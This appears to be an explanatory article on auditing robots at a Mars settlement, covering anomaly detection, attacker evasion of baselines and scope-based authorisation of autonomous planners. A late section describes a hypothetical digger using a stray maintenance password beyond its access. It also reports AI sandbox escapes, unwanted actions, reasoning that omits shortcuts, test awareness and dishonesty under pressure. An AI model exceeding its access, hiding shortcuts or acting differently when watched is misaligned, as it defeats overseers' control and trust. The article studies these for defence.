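Suppose the daily plan sends hauler 7 along the south track. At 10:20 a resident orders it to stop because a colleague is repairing the airlock there. At 10:40 an order arrives from Earth to speed up deliveries. If the hauler obeys the latest valid order, it drives towards the colleague.

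Mars was 14 light-minutes away, so news of the stop could not reach the controllers before 10:34. They sent their order at 10:26, so they were not overruling the resident. To prevent this mistake, each order could include the number of the last local event its sender knew about. The hauler would then reject any order to move from someone who had not yet heard of the stop.

At 11:14 a second order arrives, telling the hauler to resume. The controllers now know about the stop but suspect that an intruder sent it from a stolen tablet. Under the rules in the table, the hauler stays parked until a resident and the control room agree to restart it. Wrongly leaving a hauler parked is usually safer than wrongly restarting it, but the plant needs soil to produce water, and a malicious resident could stop all twelve haulers. One remedy would be to let controllers on Earth restart a hauler without a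 resident's agreement if no second resident confirmed the stop within six hours.

The opposite conflict is harder to resolve. Earth might suspect altered software and stop every hauler just before a two-week conjunction. If water ran low, residents would need a way to restart a hauler without Earth. The rules could let two residents acting together run one hauler at reduced speed while someone watched it, and require them to record their reasons for Earth to review later.

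### When a resident is the source

All of this gives residents a lot of power, and one of them may be the person misusing a robot. A resident faces no signal delay, can open a robot's casing and knows when everyone else is asleep. If the commander sent the hauler to the fuel store, the commander might also lead the investigation. Simmonds rejects the idea that a commander's training rules out negligence or crime, and cites the legal principle that nobody should judge their own case.

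Simmonds proposes that authorities on Earth investigate such disputes through written statements and questions with strict deadlines. Live cross-examination would work badly because a witness on Mars could have up to 45 minutes to prepare for the next question. Such an inquiry can establish who misused a robot, but it can't stop the misuse as it happens.

Preventing unauthorised activity depends on dividing authority. The resident who orders an unusual drive should not be able to approve it, edit its record or switch off the cameras along the route. Requiring two people for dangerous commands helps less in a crew of four than in a large control room, since the second person may be a close friend. Having one approver on Earth is therefore useful whenever the task can wait. Copies of the records should also leave the settlement automatically, and robots could sign summaries of one another's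 logs so that changing one log would leave contradictions in others.

### Too few people, too little time

In *Robots to help with human habitation in space* (Burrows, 2024), the Harvard roboticist Justin Werfel points out that astronauts may be busy during an emergency and that routine maintenance already takes up valuable time. Checking the 240 weekly false alarms in the earlier example would take each member of a four-person crew ten hours a week. A base may also be empty between missions, with no one there to ask.

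Advocates of local oversight say software could gather the evidence on each alarm first and ask residents only for what requires eyes, hands or a quick decision. Specialists on Earth would handle slow problems, such as a gearbox that wears out too fast. If this left 12 alarms a week at ten minutes each, the crew would spend two hours a week on them in total. It is unknown whether software can sort alarms that well. Tired residents might also approve whatever the orchestrator recommends, which would make their authorisation a formality. Lopez-Francos and colleagues suggest measuring workload, trust and the quality of decisions in simulated habitats on Earth.

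### Robot logs and private life

Robots that monitor one another also collect information about the people around them. A patrol robot's images could reveal who visits whom at night, and a cargo robot's log could show when each resident leaves the airlock. The ammonia prototype stores crew members' spoken answers as well as the software's interpretation of them. Removing names would do little to protect privacy in a crew of four, because everyone would recognise the voices.

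Simmonds quotes an argument that continuous monitoring on the International Space Station deters misconduct more effectively than any criminal-justice measure on Earth, but suspects that the effect could weaken as the communication delay with Earth grows. Station astronauts also go home after some months, while settlers might live under the cameras for years. A commander with free access to the recordings could use them against a critic.

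Limits on access would reduce this danger. Commands, positions and motor readings could go to Earth every day, while images and voices stayed at the settlement in encrypted storage. Opening them could require a reported incident and the consent of two people, one of them elected by the residents. The system would log each viewing and delete unused recordings after, say, 30 days. If the permanent record held only a digital fingerprint of each recording, deleting a recording would leave the rest of the audit trail intact.

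Deleting images can weaken security by destroying evidence. If sabotage takes two months to ruin a gearbox, the images of the person who tampered with it might be deleted before anyone discovers the sabotage. Keeping images from the robot workshop longer than those from the living quarters would preserve the most useful evidence with less intrusion.

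## Can a behavioural baseline separate misuse from faults and normal work?

Auditors on Earth, a monitor on the hauler and residents with a camera can all flag a trip for attention if it breaks a written rule. Otherwise they depend on the behavioural baseline, and a worn gearbox or a new haul road can look as unusual as misuse.

### How engineers build a baseline

Each method predicts what a robot should be doing and measures how far the robot departs from the prediction. The methods differ in where the prediction comes from:

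| Method | Source of the prediction | Possible alarm on a hauler |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | An engineer's safe range | Motor temperature above 90 °C |
| Forecast error | Readings from the last few minutes or hours | Battery drains faster than the recent trend |
| Reconstruction error | Usual combinations of readings | High motor current on a gentle slope |
| Command order | Commands that usually follow one another | Two unloading commands in a row |
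| Physical model | What a command should cause | Wheels turn for ten minutes but the hauler stays put |

Physical models are particularly useful for robots because an attacker who changes a sensor reading still cannot change the laws of motion. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) presents a detector that compares a robot's readings with the movements it can physically make. The detector can identify a sensor giving false readings or a hijacked motor without assuming that any particular part is uncompromised, as long as the attacker has not corrupted every sensor at once.

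For a single reading, a simple anomaly score is

score = |x − x̂| / σ

Here x is the reading, x̂ is the prediction and σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of the error during normal work. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a command should move the hauler 300 metres, and errors on past drives of this length have a standard deviation of 4 metres. If the hauler stops after 318 metres, the score is 18 / 4 = 4.5. The monitor would raise an alarm with a threshold of 3 but not with a threshold of 5.

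No threshold is correct, because each one trades false alarms against missed attacks. *Behaviour based Anomaly Detection* (2016), a study of a robotic vehicle under attack, controls this trade-off with an explicit setting that widens or narrows the range the robot classifies as normal. Alcarria and colleagues adjust the threshold automatically with extreme value theory, which uses the largest errors so far to estimate how often larger ones will occur.

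### The same command in different modes

An order to release the brakes is routine in the workshop, where a technician needs to push the hauler across a level floor. On the ramp out of the pit, with 300 kg of soil on board, the same order could send the hauler rolling backwards. A baseline for commands therefore has to take the robot's operating mode into account. One way is to score each command by how improbable it is in that mode:

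score = −log₂ P(command | mode)

If 2 per cent of all commands arrive in the workshop, the numbers might look like this:

| Situation | Probability of "release brakes" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In the workshop | 5% | 4.3 |
| Loaded, on the ramp | 0.001% | 16.6 |
| All modes combined | 0.1% | 10.0 |

A baseline that combines the modes gives the command a score of 10 wherever it arrives. It would either raise an alarm every time the command arrives in the workshop or miss it on the ramp, where it is dangerous. Separate baselines avoid this but need enough data for each mode, and a hauler that needs a tow twice a year provides very little data on towing.

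The robot's own report of its mode can also mislead. Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, describe an example from Sentinel-3, a pair of Earth-observation satellites operated by EUMETSAT, Europe's weather-satellite organisation. When an ocean-colour instrument goes into standby, its fine temperature control switches off, and its temperatures remain unusual long after it reports being back in normal mode. EUMETSAT's software therefore also reads the flight team's schedule, where engineers enter how long each operation's effects should last.

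Trollope and colleagues point out that many readings look the same in a malfunction as in a planned operation, so the software needs the schedule to tell them apart. At a settlement, that would make the schedule worth attacking, because an intruder who added a false maintenance period could suppress alarms until it ended.

### False alarms in a large fleet

Suppose the settlement grows to 200 robots, each executing 500 commands a day. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of those 100,000 daily commands raises 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 a month. If there is one real misuse a month and the detector flags it, analysts have to find it among about 3,000 false alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them takes nearly 17 hours of work a day.

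| Normal commands wrongly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 a day |
| 0.3% | 300 a day |
| 0.1% | 100 a day |
| 0.00014% | 1 a week |

These detectors are no worse than usual. The University of South Australia (2023) reported that an algorithm on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle stopped 99 per cent of attacks in which an intruder intercepts messages, with a false-positive rate below 2 per cent. One of EUMETSAT's two detectors typically uses a threshold that flags 0.3 per cent of its training data as unusual. The settlement would need a false-positive rate of about 1.4 in a million to have only one false alarm a week.

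Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of about 3.3 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and a threshold of about 4.8 gives a rate of 1.4 in a million. The hauler that drove 18 metres too far scored 4.5, so it would trigger an alarm at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. Real errors often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, in which case the threshold would have to be higher to keep the same false-alarm rate.

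To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1.4 in a million, engineers would need to test it on about 2.1 million normal commands without a single false alarm. That is three weeks of work for 200 robots, or seven months for twenty. Published tests are much smaller. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a monitor for simulated drones detected gradually falsified positions in all 20 attacked runs at every speed tested. It also raised an alarm in one of the ten runs without an attack. That is double the 5 per cent target, but ten runs are too few to estimate the rate.

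Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. If each wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of commands and their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same normal command about once in ten days. But a dust storm can affect a hauler's wheels, cameras and battery together, so the errors will often be related.

EUMETSAT uses a similar vote to look for impacts by tiny meteoroids or debris. An impact shakes the whole spacecraft, so it should disturb many readings at once, and the software reports a candidate only if at least seven of 13 readings are unusual. In data from 2017 to March 2025, it found all five suspected impacts already on record and nine weaker candidates. However, a careful attacker may change only one reading, which this vote would miss.

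### What spacecraft operators have learned

The longest published experience comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) reviews three years of ATHMoS, software that has checked telemetry from the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X since 2022. ATHMoS covers more than 1,000 types of reading. For each type, it divides a year of data into overlapping 90-minute windows, each roughly one orbit long, which gives about 17,500 examples of normal behaviour. It then measures how far each new window lies from its nearest neighbours among those examples. An odd window gets high priority only if the windows close to it in time are odd too.

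According to the team, ATHMoS found every relevant anomaly in the periods they analysed, and their main concern now is false positives. Manoeuvres and maintenance caused some. Others came from readings that switch between a few fixed values, such as status flags, because 90 minutes was too short to show their normal pattern. Engineers can relabel a false alarm as normal, and the software learns from the correction at its next retraining. If the event is rare, a few corrections may not be enough to stop the alarm returning.

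EUMETSAT had similar trouble with what Trollope and colleagues call "paranoid" detections, in which the data is unusual but an expert would consider it harmless. In one week of readings of a regulated voltage, the software flagged 43 orbits because some values were 0.25 millivolts lower than usual for about 4 per cent of each orbit. The team published no accuracy figures because it had deliberately chosen noisy readings and known faults for the trial. They consider such tools unsuitable for monitoring that needs a response within minutes or hours, and use them mostly for weekly and monthly reports. ATHMoS also works in daily batches.

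*European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, by Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, presents more than 25 years of telemetry from three missions so that researchers can compare detection methods on the same data. Engineers labelled 1,430 events, of which 157 were anomalies and 716 were rare but normal, such as unusual planned operations. Most of the rest were gaps in communication. The team tested eight detection algorithms on two of the missions.

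Some methods did well when they used only a few selected readings. On one mission, nearly all of the best method's alarms were correct, but it found only 42 per cent of the events. When the methods used all the readings, none had a precision above 6.4 per cent. Precision here is the share of alarms that are correct, with a penalty for long false alarms.

Even these results overstate how well the algorithms would find misuse. None of them could distinguish anomalies from rare normal events, so the main scores count both as correct detections. On the second mission, no algorithm accurately distinguished all nine real anomalies in the test period from the many rare normal events.

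Other teams have reported better scores on ESA's data. A forecasting model in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* reached 92.7 per cent on a combined measure of precision and detection. A version that reached 88.8 per cent needs only 59 kilobytes of memory, so a robot could easily run it. But none of the dataset's categories marks an attack, so a high score shows only that a model can find faults.

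### Why faults and attacks look alike

In 2012 an S-100 drone crashed into its ground control vehicle in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, recount that the military reportedly investigated whether North Korean interference with GPS signals was to blame. The crash alone could not settle that question. Less dramatic traces on a hauler are just as ambiguous:

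| Trace | Possible fault | Possible attack | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock jumps by an hour | Restart after radiation damage | False time signal or unauthorised clock command | Restart and command logs, clocks on other robots |
| Position disagrees with wheel movement | Wheels slip in loose soil | False position data | Camera image, sighting by another robot |
| Processor suddenly busy | Program stuck in a loop | Malicious program | List of running programs, recent software changes |

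*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) includes an attack that matches the first row. The researchers connected a simulated team of drones and ground vehicles to a separate circuit board that checks commands for safety. When they held the board's clock at zero, the board rejected every command and grounded a healthy vehicle in all ten runs. A clock that had stopped because of a fault would presumably have had the same effect.

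Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, studied how to tell faults from cyberattacks in networks of solar panels and batteries. They argue that physical measurements alone are a poor guide because sensors are noisy and examples of attacks are scarce. Their method starts with the abnormal measurement in an incident report. It traces backwards through the control software to find which inputs could have affected that value, then forwards to find which equipment the value controls. Finally, it compares the logged events along that path with patterns typical of faults and of attacks.

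If a hauler reported the wrong position, the same procedure might trace the error to a dusty sensor or to a map file that somebody had replaced. The team tried the method on five case studies, which included faults, false data and corrupted memory. One examines how the method can reach the wrong conclusion. These cases show that the method can work, but five are too few to show how often it would.

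Another option is to measure in two places. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) put one detector beside the controller and another beside the machine it controls. They proved that faults and attacks on the data produce different patterns across the two detectors, and confirmed it in simulation. On a hauler, the second detector would sit beside the wheel motors. The proof depends on a mathematical model of the machine, which is easier to write for a motor than for wheels in loose soil.

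Neither method helps much against a valid command from a stolen account, because the clock, sensors and processor all work normally. Analysts then have to check the approved plan.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

The most careful recent measurements of what a baseline can detect come from RAVEN II, a surgical robot that researchers use as an open test platform. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), Zhang, Afroze and colleagues altered attack-free recordings from the real robot to simulate three attacks: changing the position the surgeon asked for, the force of a motor, and the joint position the robot reported. They wanted to find the smallest detectable movement of the instrument's tip, and took 1 mm as the largest error a surgeon could accept.

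Their neural network judges 0.227 seconds of data at a time. For false position reports, the results depended heavily on the shape of the change:

| Change in the reported position | Smallest detectable deviation | With a limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | 0.14 mm | No workable threshold |
| Gradual ramp | 1.30 mm | No workable threshold |
| Random noise | 0.03 mm | No workable threshold |

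The middle column counts a deviation as detectable if an altered stretch of data scores higher than a normal one 90 per cent of the time. An alarm also needs a threshold, which is hard to set because a few normal stretches had very high scores. The detector makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so even an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. The team found no threshold that worked under any limit on false alarms that they could test with their data.

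Simple physical checks each covered part of the problem. Comparing motor force with reported movement could reveal false position reports of 0.81 mm or more, but probably not a change in the force itself. Comparing requested with actual position detected altered motor force at 0.53 mm. This second check was worst at detecting false requests, which had to reach 2.85 mm, because the arm follows them accurately and the two positions soon agree. False requests are therefore harder to detect from movement in robots that follow requests more accurately.

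Telemetry also gives very little warning, because the data is normal until the attacker changes something. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a gradual change becomes detectable three to ten readings before it exceeds the limit, or about 20 to 80 milliseconds at their detector's rate. A sudden change gives no warning. The recordings came from a robot under human control, and the team has not yet tested an autonomous one.

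Tests on mobile robots add some useful signals but leave similar gaps. Basan, Basan and Nekrasov (2019), in *Method for Detecting Abnormal Activity in a Group of Mobile Robots*, look for signs of attack in the robots' power consumption and the messages they exchange. A hauler flooded with false messages, for example, might use more energy for the same work. But Troha (2026), in *Georgia Tech Researchers Expose Hidden Cybersecurity Risk in Mobile Robots*, reports an experiment in which attackers used false data to take control of a mobile robot without setting off an alarm.

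### The shortage of real attacks

The researchers staged nearly all these attacks themselves, because real examples are rare. *HoneySat* (López-Morales, Planta and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of the 152 cyberattack groups in a widely used catalogue explicitly targets satellites. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* finds no public collection of attack data for four-legged robots, and nobody knows how well detectors trained on other machines would work on them.

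*ROSpace* (Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) describes one dataset for robots. It was collected by alternating attacks with normal operation on a system built on ROS 2, a common set of robot software, so researchers can measure how long a detector takes to notice an attack. However, 78 per cent of the data points come from attacks, according to *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors* (2024).

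That proportion of attacks makes a detector look far better than it would at a settlement. Suppose it finds 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of normal data. If 78 per cent of the data are attacks, 99.97 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one command in three million is misuse, 0.03 per cent of its alarms are correct.

### Baselines that go out of date

Worn wheels and new routes will gradually make a hauler's baseline out of date. Baselines for the Sentinel-3 satellites also go out of date, because the satellites' surfaces age and some temperatures slowly rise. When Trollope and colleagues compared one such temperature with older data, their software flagged all 5,198 orbits. After they corrected for the expected warming, it flagged 461, only one of them in the most serious category.

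Engineers can make this correction when they understand the cause. Otherwise they have to retrain the detector on recent data, which may already include the misuse. For example, a temperature sensor on Sentinel-3A apparently came loose and began to give slightly wrong values in November 2020, but the problem became obvious only on 16 May 2022. When Trollope and colleagues later ran their software on the old data, it flagged the change from the start. They admit that engineers would probably have ignored the warning at the time, because the values soon returned to their usual range. Someone might even have added the faulty readings to the training data, which would have hidden later faulty readings.

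An attacker could exploit a baseline that updates with recent behaviour. Suppose a detector compares each day's haul route with the average of the previous 30 days and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 3 metres. An intruder moves the route 19 centimetres closer to the airlock every day. The average lags by about 15 days, so the difference never reaches 3 metres. After 100 days, the haulers are driving 19 metres from their original route.

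DLR's use of two baselines would help here. ATHMoS keeps a model of the past month, updated daily, and a model of the past year, updated weekly. It excludes high-priority anomalies from both. In the example, a comparison with the past year's average would raise an alarm on day 17. The intruder could still avoid detection by moving the route only 1.6 centimetres a day, but would then need a year to shift it by 6 metres.

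Slow changes are also hard to see because most detectors look at short stretches of data. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that detectors based on prediction errors respond well to a sudden jump in a drone's sensor readings but stay silent during slow drift until it has built up. For RAVEN II, Zhang and colleagues calculated the limit:

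slowest visible drift = smallest detectable change / length of data examined

The detector uses 0.227 seconds of data and cannot detect a change smaller than 0.174 degrees, so it misses any drift slower than about 0.77 degrees a second. Stretching in the robot's cables caused an error of 0.8 degrees over six hours, a drift about 20,000 times slower than that limit.

An hourly comparison with a separate external sensor could reveal false drift of 0.65 mm. This check fails if the attacker also changes the readings of two motors that share a cable, and the attacker needs to know the relationship between them only to within 10 per cent. Engineers could check a hauler against a reference that is harder to falsify by having it drive a measured track once a week while a fixed camera times it. They could then compare the result with the original record, which retraining would not change.

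New robots start without a baseline. ATHMoS typically needs a year of data, while the method of Alcarria and colleagues starts making predictions in the second month. EUMETSAT found that simulated data can fill some of the gap. Adding one simulated week to the training data for the regulated voltage reduced the number of flagged orbits from 43 to four. Operators could also use an older hauler's baseline for a new one, but if both came from the factory with the same altered software, the comparison would not reveal it.

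Finally, someone could tamper with the baseline. ESA has funded a competition, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), in which participants look for hidden manipulation in forecasting models. A manipulated model could predict a night-time visit to the fuel store as normal activity.

### A field test

A convincing test would need a working fleet and analysts who did not know when attacks were coming. Twenty robots could haul soil at a desert site for a year, with delayed and interrupted communications. Engineers would set the thresholds before the test began. Halfway through, operators would open a new pit and add several robots to test the baseline against growth.

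A separate team would stage 24 misuses at random times. Half would be valid commands from a stolen account, some sent during ordinary working hours. Several of the others would develop slowly over months. The team would also cause 24 harmless faults that leave similar traces, such as a slow clock or a dirty position sensor. One group of analysts would see only the telemetry. A second group would also see the approved plans, maintenance records and software logs. Both groups would classify every alarm as misuse, fault or normal work and record how long they took.

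At 500 commands per robot per day, the fleet would execute about 3.65 million commands in the year. A false-alarm rate of 1.4 in a million would allow about five false alarms. If a group identified all 24 misuses, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that it would find at least 88 per cent of similar misuses in future.

The comparison between the groups would matter most. If the analysts with plans and logs did far better, settlements should invest in those records before buying more sensitive detectors. If neither group could recognise the valid commands sent during working hours, a baseline would still be worth having to detect faults and clumsy attacks, but settlements would have to limit what each account can order to protect against stolen accounts.

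## What counts as unauthorised when robots plan their own actions?

Limiting what each account can order is simple when each order is a single step. But a robot that plans its own actions may receive one instruction, such as "pile up six tonnes of soil at the edge of the pit by 17:00", and then make a thousand movements that no operator ordered. An auditor who tried to match each movement to a command would flag them all.

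Operators authorise a robot that plans its own actions by approving a goal and a task scope in advance. The auditor then checks whether the robot stayed within that scope.

### A scope for one digging robot

Suppose the settlement adds a digger that loosens soil for the haulers. Its scope for one day might be:

| Limit | What the digger may use |
|---|---|
| Area | The pit and a strip 20 metres wide around it |
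| Tools | Bucket and cameras, but not the rock drill |
| Energy | 6 kilowatt-hours |
| Time | 08:00 to 17:00 |
| Systems it may contact | The pit's position beacons, and the haulers for "ready to load" messages |

An action is within scope only if it satisfies all five limits. Most of them apply to each action separately, but energy is a running total, so the auditor has to add up everything the digger has used since 08:00. Here are four things the digger might do:

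| Action | Area | Tools | Energy | Time | Systems | Within scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digs around a buried boulder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps digging frozen soil after using 6 kWh | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses a maintenance password to raise its motor's power limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Digs away the foot of the haulers' ramp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

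The digger planned its own path around the boulder, which is the kind of decision operators want it to make. Exceeding its energy budget to dig frozen soil is technically a breach, but it probably harms no one, and the sensible response is to raise the budget the next day.

Using the password is more serious. The digger was behind schedule, and its planner found the password to the motor's settings in a shared folder and used it to work faster. Nobody broke in and the goal was legitimate, but no one had given the digger access to those settings.

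Digging at the ramp could make it collapse under a loaded hauler, but digging there breaks none of the limits. Whoever approved the scope permitted digging anywhere in the pit, so the action was authorised. Auditors need a separate category for actions that were permitted but harmful. Without one, investigators may spend weeks looking for an intruder when there wasn't one.

If the digger's scope listed "the haulers" without specifying which types of message it could send them, the digger could order a hauler to do something outside the digger's own limits. It is safer to count every order a robot gives to another robot as an action by the robot that gave it.

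A scope also lets an intruder do more with a stolen account, because one approval replaces hundreds of commands. An intruder who changed the strip around the pit from 20 metres to 2,000 might bring the fuel store inside it. Operators should require a second person's approval for a new scope, as they would for a software update, and auditors should compare the digger's copy with the approved version.

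### AI-planned drives on Mars

Perseverance has already driven routes that an AI model planned. It covered 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA. JPL's engineers used Claude, a model from Anthropic, to analyse orbital images and slope data. The model identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples and drew a continuous route with waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally do this work and place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the length of the route as about 400 metres, while JPL's two figures add up to 456 metres.

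Before the uplink, the engineers ran the drive commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. The check would not show whether the right people had approved the destination.

These drives posed no new problem for an auditor, because the AI model did its planning on Earth and engineers then sent the rover a route that they could later compare with the one it took. JPL has published both routes for 10 December on a single map. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* explains that the rover's AutoNav software gives it some room to deviate from its commands, so the two routes need not match exactly.

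### Planning on board

Perseverance also does some planning on Mars. For more than two years after landing in February 2021, it carried out activities at times set by people on Earth. On 5 October 2023 the mission switched to On Board Planner, software that adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes. Chien, Francis and Gaines report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that the rover now spends much less time idle.

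*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run the rover for more than 700 Martian days and carried out over 12,000 activities. The planner revises the schedule 16 times a day on average, or about once per activity. Scientists and engineers requested all those activities, so an auditor can still match each one with a request. Timing is much less informative because the schedule changes so often. The Aerospace Corporation includes legitimate commands at unexpected times among its indicators of behaviour, but an alarm for them would be of little use on this rover.

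As a partial substitute, engineers who had the planner's inputs could run the same software on Earth and check whether it produced the same schedule, since the planner searches for a workable schedule by fixed rules. A different result would suggest altered software or incomplete inputs. False inputs would go unnoticed because both copies would use them.

Future rovers may leave auditors with even fewer commands to check. NASA (2026) tested a four-wheeled prototype that drove about 26 km through the Colorado Desert in California with little help from operators. Human planners setting a waypoint every 100 metres would have had to choose about 260.

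### Robots that share out the work

NASA's CADRE mission, which consists of three rovers and a base station, will leave more of the planning to the robots. According to Robohub's *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (September 2026), CADRE is due to launch in late 2026 and will be the first group of rovers NASA has operated beyond Earth as a single autonomous system. JPL says the experiments will last about 14 Earth days, the daylight part of one lunar day.

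Rabideau, Russino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Cooperative Autonomy on the Moon*, describe how the team turns an order such as "explore this region" into movements:

1. Operators send a network of tasks and mark the regions of interest.
2. The robots elect a leader, favouring one that is well within its temperature and power limits.
3. The leader collects information about every robot's condition from a shared database, makes a plan and sends each robot its tasks by radio.
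4. Each robot carries out its tasks and monitors its own limits. If it breaks a limit or a task fails, it tells the leader, which stops the whole team and makes a new plan.
5. If the leader comes too close to its own limits or stops working, another robot takes over. The team stops the old leader's tasks before the new leader plans again.

An order to drive could therefore come from one robot in the morning and another in the afternoon. To establish which robot gave an order, an auditor would need a record of which robot was leader and which version of the plan was in force at each moment. The limits Rabideau and colleagues give as examples, heat and power, protect the robots from damage. A settlement would have to add limits on where the robots may go and what they may contact.

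NASA tried a looser arrangement in the summer of 2026 with a project called ASTRA (Adaptive Sensing Technology for Responsive Autonomy). A drone and two rovers worked together at a test site in Blacksburg, Virginia. The drone looked for interesting places, one rover mapped the ground with a laser scanner, and the other had an arm for handling samples. As Antipov (2026) explains in *NASA научило роботов исследовать другие миры без подсказок с Земли*, people set the scientific goal, the priorities and the acceptable level of risk. The software then chose a robot for each job by weighing distance, speed, scientific value and the chance of losing the machine. ASTRA is still experimental, and NASA has not announced a mission for it.

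During the tests, the drone spotted a target that was not in the plan. Antipov reports that the system sent another available robot to inspect it without abandoning the main task. But Vazquez (2026) writes in *Robots con inteligencia artificial trabajando en equipo sin ayuda humana* that the fleet paused its work to assess the find, then reorganised the plan. In either case, nobody had ordered the inspection, and NASA had hoped to see this behaviour.

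Risk limits are harder to audit than the digger's limits. Anyone with reliable position data can check whether a robot stayed within 20 metres of a pit, but checking whether it kept to an acceptable level of risk depends on the software's estimate of that risk. If the software estimates a 1 per cent chance of losing a rover when the real chance is 10 per cent, the rover may enter a crater its operators would have avoided, and its records will show full compliance. Auditors would need the data behind each estimate to recalculate it.

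### AI models that exceed their access

Perseverance's planner schedules activities that people have requested, so it would not use a stray password. A digger that planned with a general-purpose AI model might, because these models can read files and write and run code. Robots could well use such models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists substantial progress on robotics evaluations among its newest model's results.

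Developers test whether a model stays within its permissions by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files and systems it can reach. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

Although these tests used software rather than robots, they are relevant to the digger's password because a robot's computer also holds files and credentials. They provide no evidence about whether a model would drive a machine out of its permitted area.

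Even a low rate would matter if opportunities were common. A digger that came across one opportunity a day and took it 3 per cent of the time would have a 60 per cent chance of exceeding its access at least once in 30 days. The real number of opportunities would depend on how carefully engineers kept stray passwords off the robot's computer.

One published figure is much lower than this assumed rate. In a report that covers the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored. At that rate, a fleet of twenty robots that each made 500 decisions a day would take fewer than one such action a day. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, which the company rated as a low-severity incident.

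When the model took unwanted actions in Anthropic's monitoring, it was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The digger's use of the password was similar. An auditor who looked only for sabotage or theft could easily miss it, because the robot would be doing its job, and faster than usual.

### Written reasoning as an audit record

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is attractive evidence for an auditor because position and motor current show what the digger did but not why. If the digger had written "I will use the maintenance password to catch up", the auditor could quickly establish why it acted.

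A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. Training could make this more likely. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

A settlement that bought a robot might not know how the developer had trained its model. It should therefore treat an admission in the robot's reasoning as a good lead, but shouldn't assume that nothing happened if the reasoning contains no admission. Comparing the digger's record of contacts with other systems against its scope would give better evidence of whether it had used the password.

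Asking the robot afterwards has a similar weakness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed standing instructions to say things it knew were false. The robot's answers could therefore depend on who wrote its instructions.

### When a model suspects a test

Operators would test a digger on Earth before sending it to Mars. But the digger's AI model might infer that it was probably being tested, because Earth's gravity and sunlight differ from those on Mars.

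A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it behaves differently when it believes it isn't. But if a digger stayed within its scope in a thousand trials on Earth, operators couldn't be sure how much of that was a response to being tested. Records of ordinary work are better evidence, so auditing has to continue after the robot passes its tests.

### Tight or loose scopes

People who put auditing first want tight scopes. If the digger may use only one corner of the pit, one tool and a small energy budget, almost any misuse will break a limit, and an on-board monitor can check those limits as the digger works.

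The drawback is lost work. With one new plan a day, a digger that runs out of its energy budget at 15:40 has to stop until the next morning, losing 80 minutes of a nine-hour shift, or about 15 per cent. Near the Moon's south pole, Robohub points out, an idle rover also uses stored energy it can't replace until the Sun returns. Experience on Mars supports giving robots some freedom. On-board planning has raised Perseverance's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). That gain came mainly from flexible timing, though, so it is weak evidence for letting a robot choose its own destinations or tools.

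Loose scopes leave auditors with little to detect. If the digger may go anywhere in the settlement and use any tool at any hour, a trip to the fuel store at two in the morning is authorised. An intruder who took control of the digger could do a lot of damage without breaking any limits.

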